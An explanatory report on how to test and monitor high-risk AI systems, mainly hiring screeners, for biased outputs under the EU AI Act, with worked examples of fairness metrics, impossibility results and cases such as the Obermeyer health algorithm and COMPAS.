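# Testing and monitoring high-risk AI systems for biased outputs, and how fine-grained the tests must be

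## What biased outputs are and what makes a system high-risk

Bias testing means checking whether an AI system's outputs put some groups of people at an unfair disadvantage. The outputs are scores, rankings, recommendations and decisions about people, such as who reaches a shortlist, who gets a loan or which patient a nurse sees first. A system can look accurate on average and still fail a small group badly, because that group's results have little effect on the average. Testers therefore break the results down by group, and they have to decide how narrowly to define the groups.

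The main European law on the subject is the AI Act, a 2024 EU regulation that sets duties for systems it classes as high-risk. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) interviewed developers, users and experts, and reported that many in the field do not know how to systematically assess or reduce the risks to fundamental rights.

### Two forms of bias

Deman (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*, cites a European Commission definition under which algorithmic bias means "systematic and repeatable errors" by a computer that lead to unfair results. The word "systematic" usefully distinguishes bias, a pattern that would recur with the next thousand candidates, from a single mistake, such as one good candidate missing an interview. The word "errors" is less useful, because a system can copy its training data faithfully and still be biased. Deman gives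 the case of St George's Hospital, where a system trained on prejudiced admissions decisions disadvantaged women and racial minorities. That system would have scored well if it had been tested against the old decisions.

As a working definition, a biased output systematically disadvantages people in one of two ways. The system may treat a person differently because of group membership, which EU equality law calls direct discrimination, or it may apply one rule to everybody that burdens a group without good reason, which the law calls indirect discrimination. Under Council Directive 2000/43, which covers racial and ethnic origin, direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of that origin. Indirect discrimination means an apparently neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate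 aim by appropriate and necessary means. A hospital that requires nurses to be licensed may turn away more people from one group than from another, but it has an obvious good reason for the requirement.

The two forms often occur together. In 2013 the Dutch tax authorities introduced a self-learning algorithm to find errors and fraud in childcare benefit claims. It used nationality as a risk factor, so non-Dutch citizens got higher risk scores. According to Deman, the authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of families and made them repay large sums, and some parents lost custody of their children. Using nationality in the score was different treatment, and the harm fell on a group.

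Either form can also occur alone. PredPol, a program that predicts where crime will happen, did not use race as an input and applied the same rule to every neighbourhood. Yet Deman reports that Lum and Isaac analysed PredPol in Oakland and found that it directed drug policing at Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at comparable rates. Repeated rounds widened this disparity, because more patrols produced more recorded arrests, which went back into the program as data.

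A hypothetical screener for job applications shows the reverse. It requires three years of experience from men and five from women. The women who apply have longer careers, so 30% of each sex passes and the totals show no gap. But the screener rejects a woman with four years of experience and accepts a man with the same CV. Comparing group totals cannot reveal this, so a tester has to compare men and women with similar qualifications.

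The PredPol case also shows why deleting the protected attribute from the data is a weak remedy, since other details can act as proxies for it. Deman mentions postcodes, which can reveal ethnic background, and career gaps, which can reveal sex. Proxies make it hard to prove that a decision was based on the attribute itself, so lawyers tend to find indirect discrimination the better fit. But indirect discrimination is also difficult to argue, because "objectively justified" is open-ended and parties can dispute it for a long time.

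A bias test measures a difference, such as a gap between two groups, but it cannot settle that argument, because discrimination is a legal judgment about whether the gap has an acceptable reason. Deman reads the AI Act as a product-safety law that deals with bias in the technical sense and leaves judgments about discrimination to existing equality law. Meding (2025), in *It's complicated*, suggests more tentatively that the Act's high-risk rules might point both to traditional discrimination law and to the fairness measures of computer science. On either reading, a team needs to measure the gap before considering whether it amounts to discrimination.

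### What makes a system high-risk

*Article 3* of the AI Act, published by the European Commission, defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The Act sets two routes by which a system becomes high-risk, rather than requiring each company to assess that combination from scratch. The first is product safety, which covers AI that is a safety component of certain regulated products, or is itself such a product. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives robot-assisted surgery as an example. The second is a list of uses in *Annex III*, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu.

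The list covers eight areas, and within each area only the named uses make a system high-risk. In recruitment, these include placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The European Commission's *Employment* examples list a tool that ranks CVs and proposes a "top 5" as high-risk. A tool that only schedules interviews is not high-risk, nor is one that helps candidates rewrite their own CVs. The Commission is concerned that hiring systems may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination.

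In lending, the Act lists systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. Under the European Commission's *Essential Services* examples, a credit agency's scoring system is high-risk even when another company uses the score, and the decision may concern housing or a telephone contract rather than a loan. The Act also lists systems for risk assessment and pricing in individuals' life and health insurance. Its preamble, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, warns that such systems can lead to "financial exclusion and discrimination".

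The high-risk list includes systems that evaluate eligibility for public healthcare and systems that set priorities among emergency patients, where an error can be fatal. AI inside a regulated product is classed as high-risk through the product-safety route. According to the Commission, a system is exempt if it only summarises medical reports for an official who must read the relevant information anyway.

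Some uses of AI in policing are illegal altogether. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Act restricts crime prediction about individuals, but the ban does not cover a system that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. Such a system is high-risk instead. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* page gives reasons for care, including the imbalance of power between police and citizens and the possibility of arrest or loss of liberty.

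The purpose the developer intends for a system determines whether it is high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement does not change the classification, so a CV-ranking tool remains high-risk even if a recruiter approves each list. A company also cannot avoid the classification by splitting the tool into modules that look harmless, because the Commission assesses them in combination. High-risk systems may go on the market if they meet requirements on matters such as accuracy and risk management.

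A developer may exempt a listed system only if it does no more than perform a narrow procedural or preparatory task, improve work that a human has already completed, or look for patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment. A system cannot be exempted if it profiles people, which means processing personal data automatically to evaluate things like their performance at work. Most screeners that score applicants do this. The European Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems are still a draft, which it published on 19 May and took comments on until 23 June (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*).

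### When the EU rules apply

The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. Less than a month before, EU legislators postponed them. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation dated 8 July, set two new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and policing;
- 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products.

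One reason was that the technical standards were missing. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, since updated, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published a first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

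Under the amending regulation, the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. An employer that installs a screener in November 2027 and never alters it could remain exempt for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. The AI Act does not change equality law, so an employer whose screener discriminates today can already be in breach of it.

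### Who is responsible, and three kinds of check

The Act divides most duties between a provider and a deployer. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. The deployer uses the system under its own authority for non-private purposes. A software company that sells a screener is a provider, and the employer that buys it is a deployer. An employer that builds and uses its own screener is both.

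The division matters for testing because neither party has all the relevant information. The provider knows the design and can run tests before the first sale, but does not know who will apply to a particular customer. The deployer can see who applies but often knows little about how the software calculates a score.

An evaluation before release tests whether the system is fit to use at all. It relies on what the Act calls testing data, which are used to independently check the system's expected performance before it goes on the market. The result is a forecast, and the people in the test data may differ from those who later apply.

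Monitoring after release draws on evidence from real use. The Act defines post-market monitoring as the provider's work of collecting and reviewing experience with a system to spot any need for correction. A deployer can run the same sort of test on its own records. This evidence is more realistic than a forecast, but it arrives after any bias has already harmed people.

In an outside audit, somebody other than the provider or deployer checks the system, either before or after release. The auditor may be an accredited body that tests and certifies products. The European Parliament and Council have also allowed the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement arm for AI, to appoint independent experts and auditors for the systems it supervises. An independent audit helps only if the auditor has enough access to the system and its data to find problems.

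### Counting the outcomes of a decision

All three kinds of check start from the same count. Take a decision with two possible answers, such as whether to shortlist an applicant, and assume for now that somebody knows who is qualified. Suppose 100 people apply, 40 are qualified, and the system shortlists 30.

| | Shortlisted | Not shortlisted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 24 true positives | 16 false negatives | 40 |
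| Unqualified | 6 false positives | 54 true negatives | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

"Positive" or "negative" refers to the system's answer, and "true" or "false" to whether it was right. The 16 false negatives are qualified people the system turned away, and the six false positives are unqualified people it let through.

The system was correct for 24 + 54 = 78 of the 100 applicants, an accuracy of 78%. A system that rejected everybody would be correct for 60 of them, so 78% is less impressive than it looks. Accuracy also doesn't distinguish between false negatives and false positives, which harm different people. In hiring, a false negative denies an applicant a chance at a job, while a false positive mainly means the employer holds an unnecessary interview. In fraud detection, a positive result is an accusation, and a false positive can ruin a family, as happened in the Netherlands.

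The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable output. Here it is 30 out of 100, or 30%. For a fraud detector, the favourable output is not being flagged, so the selection rate is the share of the group that the system does not flag. Most fairness measures compare groups on this rate or on one calculated from the four outcomes.

The selection rate has the practical advantage that it can be calculated without knowing who was really qualified. Counting the four outcomes requires that knowledge, which is hard to get because an employer rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have done. The employer must also decide what "qualified" means, and that choice can introduce bias. In an example Deman takes from the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst, an employer that defines a good employee by expected length of stay, rather than by productivity, may disadvantage groups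 that have changed jobs more often in the past.

### The worked example

From here on, this report uses a fictional employer as its example. The employer receives 10,000 applications a year and uses an AI screener, bought from a software company, to decide which applicants its recruiters will consider. The employer is the deployer, and the software company is the provider. The system is high-risk because filtering applications is a listed use, even though the recruiters may overrule the screener.

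The applicants are 4,000 white men, 4,000 white women, 1,000 Black men and 1,000 Black women. Real applicants would belong to more groups and differ in age, disability and other ways, but using only four groups keeps the arithmetic simple. The screener shortlists about 29% of applicants, or about 2,900 people a year.

That overall rate is a poor guide to how any one group fares. Black women make up a tenth of the applicants. If their selection rate fell by ten percentage points and nothing else changed, 100 fewer Black women would reach the shortlist each year, and the overall rate would fall from 29% to 28%.

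## Turning a feared harm into a claim that can be tested

The fear that the screener is unfair to older applicants is reasonable, but it doesn't specify what a tester should count. The team first has to work out where in the process older people could lose out, and why. Then, before looking at any results, it has to write down which result would count as a failure.

EU law requires providers of high-risk systems to do much of this work. *Article 9*, the European Commission's official text of the AI Act's risk-management duty, requires a provider to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, evaluate them, and reduce them to a level it judges acceptable, repeating the process throughout the system's life. The provider must also test the system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so it must choose the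 measure and the pass mark in advance.

The law does not set the threshold a system must meet to pass a test. StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management* summarises a draft European standard that would require providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft does not specify acceptable levels either.

### Mapping the decision

The team starts by following one application from the advert to the interview and noting each point where software affects what happens to the person. The fictional employer has six such points:

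1. An advertising platform decides who sees the job advert.
2. The screener parses the CV, which means extracting details such as jobs, dates and qualifications.
3. It gives the applicant a score.
4. It ranks the applicants by score.
5. A cut-off decides who reaches the shortlist.
6. A recruiter reviews the shortlist and may overrule it.

For each point, the team notes who uses the output, what they do with it and how an error would harm the applicant. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) uses a similar template for hospital risk scores.

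Mapping a real process can show how much an organisation may not know about it. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited Barcelona's public employment agency, Barcelona Activa, on behalf of the audit firm Eticas.ai. The agency's analysts search a commercial database of candidates and draw up shortlists for employers. The audit divided this process into seven stages and recorded the main risk and what the agency could see at each. The agency kept no record of the analysts' search terms, the candidates the database left out or the reasons for rejecting someone. The database let analysts filter candidates by sex and age, and nobody could tell afterwards whether they had done so.

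The team can also use the map to decide where to measure. Women made up 51.5% of Barcelona Activa's registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But for full-time jobs, analysts shortlisted 9.0% of women and 11.9% of men. Comparing only the first and last stages would have missed that gap.

The team also has to list the people who never reach the system. Adults aged 55 and over are 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force, yet Galdón-Clavell found none in about 497,000 records. They may not have registered, searches or employers' requirements may have excluded them, or somebody may have cut them from the data. The audit revealed their absence by comparing the candidates with official labour statistics. Comparing shortlisting rates could not have revealed it, because the records contained nobody in that age group. The employer can make the same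 comparison for its applicants and count how many people start the application form without finishing it.

A map is most useful when the employer also logs which software handled each application. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US lawsuit, job applicants allege that hiring tools from the software company Workday discriminate. More than 15,000 people have joined the part of the case about age, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday replies that there is no evidence its AI scored them, that two companies built the three disputed features, and that each customer chooses which features to switch on. Two people who applied through Workday may therefore have encountered different software, and without a log neither side can easily show which software handled each application.

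### How a group can lose out

At each point on the map, the team names a mechanism that could disadvantage a group. The claim "the parser drops foreign qualifications" can be tested with CVs that list such qualifications, whereas "the algorithm may be biased" is too vague to suggest a test.

Bias can enter hiring before anyone applies. The survey *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2023) reports that platforms which maximise clicks show job adverts to different sexes and races according to stereotypes, even when the employer asks for a neutral audience. An advert on a site popular with young people will also reach fewer older people.

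Parsing can go wrong when data are missing or unusual. Job platforms hold less information about people who rarely use them, and incomplete profiles can rank lower. Software that assesses video interviews may misread the short answers of someone with a speech impairment, or the eye contact of someone with impaired sight.

At the scoring stage, a feature may act as a proxy for group membership. A career gap can be a proxy for sex, and names and spoken languages can indicate a migration background. If the screener uses a large language model, the model may rate the same CV differently when only the name changes.

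Language models can also favour their own writing. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) describes a simulation in which five human-written CVs and five AI-written versions with the same content competed for four interviews. On average, candidates who had used the same model as the evaluator were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than those with human-written CVs. If some groups have less access to these tools, they will be at a disadvantage. A team that looked only for effects of sex, race and age might never think of this mechanism.

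Rankings and cut-offs can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in outcomes. If the cut-off is 70, an applicant who loses two points to a parsing error drops from 71 to 69 and is left off the list. Recruiters also look most closely at the top of a ranking, so a few places can matter even to an applicant who passes.

Human review may reduce a gap or widen it. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) studied a real recruitment platform and found that recruiters who searched by hand produced lists fairer by gender than those the AI produced alone, and that more deliberation made the recruiters' lists even fairer. But Fabris and colleagues warn that recruiters may rely too heavily on the software. The employer should therefore measure results before and after the recruiters' review.

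A team that tests for the wrong mechanism may get a falsely reassuring result. Roy and colleagues built artificial patient data with known causes of bias and used it to test a method for diagnosing them. The method classified all 144 controlled cases correctly. When they gave it the wrong list of proxy features, it correctly diagnosed none of 48 cases and gave no sign that it had failed. Because the data were artificial, the experiment cannot show how often this happens in hospitals.

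### A bad target: predicting cost instead of need

Bias can also come from the training target, the outcome a system learns to predict. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) documented a well-known case in American healthcare. Health systems there run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so they use commercial software to decide who needs them most. The industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million people a year.

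At the large academic hospital in the study, a score above the 97th percentile automatically put a patient forward for the programme, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider it. The researchers had data that outside testers rarely get: the software's inputs, scores and target, and records of the patients' later health. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015.

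The software did not use race, yet Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the 3.8 for white patients. They also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes and anaemia, so the gap probably did not just reflect how doctors record diagnoses. To estimate the effect on places, the researchers simulated swapping healthier white patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

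The software underrated Black patients' needs because it used the predicted cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. This looked reasonable because sicker people tend to cost more, but Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. As a result, even accurate predictions of cost made Black patients seem to need less care than they did. The researchers suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including difficulty with transport and childcare, lower trust in the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients.

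Testing how accurately the software predicted cost would not have revealed any of this. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A careful team could have broken its results down by race and still found almost nothing wrong, because the test would have used cost as a stand-in for health, just as the software did. Finer groups would not have helped unless the team also compared patients' health.

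Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the target:

| Target | Black share of the highest-risk group |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

Each model predicted all three outcomes reasonably well, so overall accuracy would have given a developer little reason to prefer the fairer one.

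Doctors corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health within each score band would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. By its count, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

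An employer can make the same kind of mistake, as in the earlier example of judging employees by expected length of stay. Supervisors' ratings are also a doubtful target because, as Fabris and colleagues note, they may be biased against women and Black employees. A screener that learns to predict high ratings could therefore mark down applicants from groups that earlier managers rated unfairly. The employer should ask its software supplier what the score predicts and check whether that outcome measures good work equally well for every group.

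### Risks that developers miss

Developers can work out many risks from a system's design, but applicants encounter some that the design does not reveal. The Workday case began in 2023 with one applicant, Derek Mobley. According to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026), Mobley alleged discrimination for being Black, over 40 and disabled. *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (Hale, 2026) reports the allegation that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered his applications. The case is still in court, but if the account is right, each employer would have seen a single rejected application, and only Mobley could have noticed the pattern.

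The employer can sort its complaints by the six points on its map. If it receives five complaints that the form rejects a foreign postcode, the problem is probably in parsing, and a tester can check this in an afternoon. The employer can also ask people with different disabilities to try the form before it goes live. Recital 65 in the AI Act's preamble advises providers to involve "experts and external stakeholders" when relevant.

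National equality bodies, the public agencies that counter discrimination, are another source because they handle cases against many employers. *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (Mittelstadt, 2024) explains that the Act gives designated bodies a right to see a high-risk system's documentation. If the documentation is not enough, they can ask the authority that supervises the market to arrange tests.

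Complaints are useful for finding risks, but they don't measure them well because people complain only if they suspect a problem. A patient whose risk score was too low had no way of knowing that an equally sick patient had scored higher. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a system is fair.

### Deciding which risks to test first

The team will soon have more possible mechanisms than it can test. Article 9 prescribes no rating scale, but a simple one can rate each harm by its severity, how many people it affects, whether anyone can reverse it, and how likely anyone is to notice it. Severity covers more than financial loss, since the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) mentions physical, psychological, societal and economic harm.

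Here is how the fictional employer might rate three risks, assuming that 1,000 of its applicants are 50 or over:

| Risk | Severity | People affected a year | Reversible? | Would anyone notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The score marks down long careers | High: a lost chance of a job | Up to 1,000 | Rarely, once someone else has the job | Unlikely |
| The parser cannot read CVs made with some assistive software | High: a lost chance of a job | Perhaps 50 | Rarely | Very unlikely, because the CV simply gets a low score |
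| Automatic emails use the wrong title | Low: annoyance | Perhaps 500 | Yes, with an apology | Very likely |

Converting these ratings to numbers and multiplying them can rank a trivial problem above a serious one because the trivial one affects more people. The email error affects ten times as many people as the parsing error but matters far less. A better rule is to test every severe and irreversible risk, starting with those that nobody would notice, since they can continue for years. This rule puts the parsing error near the top even though it affects only about 50 people.

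### Writing the claim

To address its fear about older applicants, the team might first claim that "the screener treats applicants of all ages fairly." No test could refute this claim, because it does not define fair treatment. If the screener shortlisted half as many older applicants as younger ones, its defenders could say that the older ones were less suitable.

A second claim, which sounds more precise, is that applicants with the same score get the same decision, whatever their age. This cannot fail either, because the screener applies one cut-off to everybody. Any bias would be in the score, which this claim does not test. The health software could have passed a similar test.

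A useful claim names a result that could actually occur and would count as failure. It has seven parts:

| Part | The employer's choice |
|---|---|
| Output | A place on the screener's shortlist, before recruiters review it |
| Groups | Applicants aged 50 or over, and applicants aged 30 to 49 |
| Comparison | The older group's selection rate against the younger group's |
| Data | All 10,000 applications, scored by the current version of the screener |
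| Period | January to December of last year |
| Tolerance | The older group's rate may be at most five percentage points lower |
| Action if it fails | Recruiters read every application without the score until the provider corrects the screener and it passes a new test |

The claim is that the current screener, applied to last year's applications, shortlists people aged 50 or over at a rate no more than five percentage points below that of people aged 30 to 49. The five-point tolerance is only an example, since the choice of tolerance needs its own justification. The claim should also state what the team will do if the test shows a larger gap, because a team that waits for a bad result before discussing its response will be tempted to explain the result away.

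Suppose the screener shortlists 25% of applicants aged 50 or over (250 of 1,000) and 32% of those aged 30 to 49 (1,600 of 5,000). The gap is seven percentage points, so the claim fails. The remaining 4,000 applicants are under 30, and the screener shortlists about 26% of them (1,050), perhaps because they have less experience.

If the team had compared the older applicants with everybody under 50, the younger group's rate would have been 2,650 out of 9,000, or 29.4%. The gap would have shrunk to 4.4 points, and the claim would have passed. A team that chose its comparison group after seeing these figures could therefore have decided whether the claim passed.

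## Choosing the measure of unfairness and the gap to tolerate

The claim about older applicants was based on the selection rates of two age groups. The team could instead have compared how often the screener missed qualified people in each group, or how often its high scores were correct. These comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system, so the team has to choose among them before it decides how large a gap to accept.

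### Four measures and what they protect

The impact ratio divides one group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ highest selection rate of any group

A ratio of 1 means that both groups reach the shortlist at the same rate, so the measure protects a group's share of the opportunity. But an employer could raise the ratio to 1 by shortlisting people from the disadvantaged group at random, which would do little for the qualified people in it.

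The difference in true positive rates looks only at qualified people:

difference = (qualified people selected in A ÷ all qualified people in A) − (the same share in B)

One measure of unfairness is the difference between groups in the share of qualified people who are rejected. Computer scientists call a difference of zero "equal opportunity". Keeping this difference small protects qualified people from a higher risk of rejection because of their group, but the measure ignores what happens to unqualified people.

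The equalized odds difference covers both. Roy and colleagues define it as the larger of two gaps, where TPR is the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate:

equalized odds difference = max(|TPR of A − TPR of B|, |FPR of A − FPR of B|)

A value of zero means that the chance is the same in both groups, both for qualified people and for unqualified people. The value doesn't show which kind of error is unequal, so a team should also report the separate gaps for qualified and unqualified people.

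Calibration by group concerns the meaning of a score. Among people in a group who receive a score of s, a share s should turn out to be qualified:

share qualified, among people in the group with score s = s

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) explains why this matters to the person using the score. If 70% of men with a score of 70 were qualified but only 50% of women with that score were, a recruiter who noticed would have a reason to discount women's scores.

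To measure calibration, testers sort people into bands by score and compare the average score in each band with the share of people in it who are qualified. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of people in each band. Suppose 900 people in a group score about 20% and 20% of them are qualified, while 100 people score about 70% and only 50% of them are qualified. The expected calibration error is only 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 20 = 2 percentage points, even though the scores are wrong by 20 points in the band that determines who gets an interview. Roy and colleagues therefore also report the largest gap in any band.

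A well-calibrated screener can still treat a group very unfairly. If a fifth of a group's applicants are qualified, the screener could give every applicant in the group a score of 20%. The scores would be perfectly calibrated for that group, but with a cut-off of 50%, none of its applicants would reach the shortlist.

### One screener, conflicting verdicts

Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 applicants each, and the screener makes errors at the same rates in both. The only difference is that 400 people in A are qualified and 200 in B.

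| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 400 | 200 |
| Qualified and selected | 320 | 160 |
| Unqualified and selected | 60 | 80 |
| Selected in total | 380 | 240 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Share of those selected who are qualified | 84% | 67% |

The equalized odds difference is zero, so the screener passes that test. The impact ratio is 24% ÷ 38% = 0.63, a large shortfall for group B. The last row also shows a gap. Researchers call equality on that row "predictive parity", the counterpart of calibration for a system that outputs only yes or no. A recruiter who interviews the shortlisted candidates will find that one in three from B is unqualified, compared with about one in six from A, and may start to distrust the B candidates.

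The employer could try to fix each failure, but doing so would make the currently equal true positive or false positive rates unequal. To select 240 people from each group, the screener would have to reject at least 160 of A's 400 qualified applicants. A's true positive rate would then be at most 60%, compared with 80% in B. For 84% of the selected B applicants to be qualified, with 160 qualified people still selected, the screener could select only 30 unqualified people from B. B's false positive rate would then fall to 3.75%, while A's stayed at 10%.

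### Letting the harm pick the measure

The team should first consider whom an error would hurt. In hiring, the serious error is rejecting someone who could do the job, so the difference in true positive rates between groups fits best. Selection rates are still worth reporting, because the employer can always calculate them.

In fraud detection, the main concern is the honest claimant. Suppose a detector checks 10,000 families in each of two groups, and 100 families in each group have committed fraud. It catches 80 of those 100 in each group, so the true positive rates are equal. But it also flags 1% of honest families in one group and 3% in the other, wrongly accusing 99 families in the first and 297 in the second. Only the false positive rate shows the problem clearly. The impact ratio is 0.98, close to parity, because it compares the shares of all families who receive the favourable output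 of not being flagged (96.2% ÷ 98.2%).

In medicine, the measure to compare across groups is often the rate of missed cases. Roy and colleagues examined three kinds of hospital prediction, asking who reads the score, what it triggers and how each error affects the patient. A warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, should not miss more cases in one group than in another, because each hour's delay before effective treatment of septic shock lowers survival by roughly 7.6%. They recommend comparing missed cases at a fixed alarm rate, since a hospital could otherwise find more cases by sounding more alarms, and staff would learn to ignore the alarms. Scores that predict death in hospital are harder to judge, because a false negative can leave a deteriorating patient without intensive care and a false positive can push a family into an early conversation about ending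 treatment.

The same prediction can call for different measures in different uses. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, studied scores that predict whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. If a high score brings a longer sentence, the false positive rate matters most to people who would not have reoffended. If all high-risk defendants get one sentence and everyone else gets a shorter one, such people in the worse-off group serve longer on average, by the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the extra time. With a gap of 20 percentage points and two extra years, that is nearly five months. But some probation services use such scores to decide who gets support. A high score is then a benefit, and the harm falls on people who would reoffend but get a low score.

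### Why a system cannot pass every test

The conflict between measures became a public dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to receive a high-risk score. Northpointe, the tool's maker, replied that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova analysed the records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that both were right. The tool satisfied predictive parity at ProPublica's cut-off and at every higher one, but its error rates were unequal at all of these cut-offs.

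Chouldechova showed that this was unavoidable. If p is the share of a group that reoffends (or, in hiring, is qualified) and PPV is the share of positive results that are correct, then:

FPR = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × TPR

The formula follows from counting. A group's true positives make up p × TPR of its members. Multiplying by (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV gives the false positives, and dividing by 1 − p gives their share of the people who should have had a negative result. If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but a different p, their false positive rates must differ, unless the system makes no false positives or finds no true positives. In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so some imbalance was certain.

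Kleinberg and colleagues proved a version for scores. They required calibration in each group, the same average score for qualified people in both groups, and the same average score for unqualified people in both groups. A system can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or both groups have the same share of qualified people.

The proof takes a few lines. Let x be the average score of qualified people and y that of unqualified people. If the scores are calibrated, the average score in a group equals the share who are qualified, so:

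p × x + (1 − p) × y = p, which rearranges to y = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − x)

In group A, where p is 0.4, y must be 0.67 × (1 − x). In group B, where p is 0.2, y must be 0.25 × (1 − x). Both can be true only if x is 1 and y is 0, so every qualified person must score 100% and every unqualified person must score 0%.

The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to a panel of human recruiters. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a system can come close to meeting all three conditions only when it is close to one of the two exceptions. If the groups are similar, the remaining difference can be small. For example, if 38% of group B were qualified instead of 20%, equal reliability and equal true positive rates would require a false positive rate of 9.2% in B against 10% in A, and few people would object to that difference.

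The result shouldn't excuse every failed test. It concerns equality on several measures at once, so the employer can still equalise the one that matters most. It also takes the shares of qualified people as given. If the employer's definition of "qualified" is itself biased, that bias may partly explain both the difference between A and B and the conflict.

### The four-fifths rule

The best-known threshold for any of these measures comes from American employment law. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures to tell employers how the government would judge their hiring tests. Under the guidelines, agencies would generally treat an impact ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of "adverse impact" on a race, sex or ethnic group. The ratio for groups A and B is 0.63, well below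 that threshold.

The rule was a rough guide to which cases deserved a closer look. A ratio of 0.7 did not prove discrimination, since an employer could defend a test that the job required. The guidelines also allowed agencies to disregard large differences that rested on small numbers, and to act on smaller ones, such as a ratio of 0.85, if they were statistically and practically significant.

The four-fifths rule is seriously unreliable when few people apply. Suppose ten men and ten women apply, and each has a 50% chance of selection. The lower selection rate will still fall below four-fifths of the higher one about 56% of the time, by chance. If the employer selects five men, it passes if it selects four women and fails if it selects three. When many people apply, the rule can miss a disparity that affects thousands of them. An employer that selects 50% of 50,000 men and 42% of 50,000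 women passes with a ratio of 0.84, although it would have selected 4,000 more women at the men's rate.

TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports that the EEOC voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to rescind the guidelines' selection standards, including the four-fifths rule. According to the law firm Ogletree, the agency's agenda listed January 2027 as the effective date. The vote does not change Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which still makes employers liable for disparate impact, the American counterpart of indirect discrimination.

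Federal agencies have become less willing to enforce that liability. The Federal Trade Commission also gave up disparate-impact cases in August, as Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports, and a case before the Supreme Court may affect employment law too. But applicants can still sue. Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair who opposes the retreat, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the 1964 Act rightly judges any screening device by whether it measures what the job requires. An employer can keep 0.8 as a warning threshold, but it should not treat a pass as legal protection.

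### Why even the best predictor performs unequally

A gap may appear even when a system makes the best possible use of the information in the CVs. The best possible predictor gives each person the true probability of the outcome given the available information. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) showed in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that its performance will generally differ between groups when the groups themselves differ.

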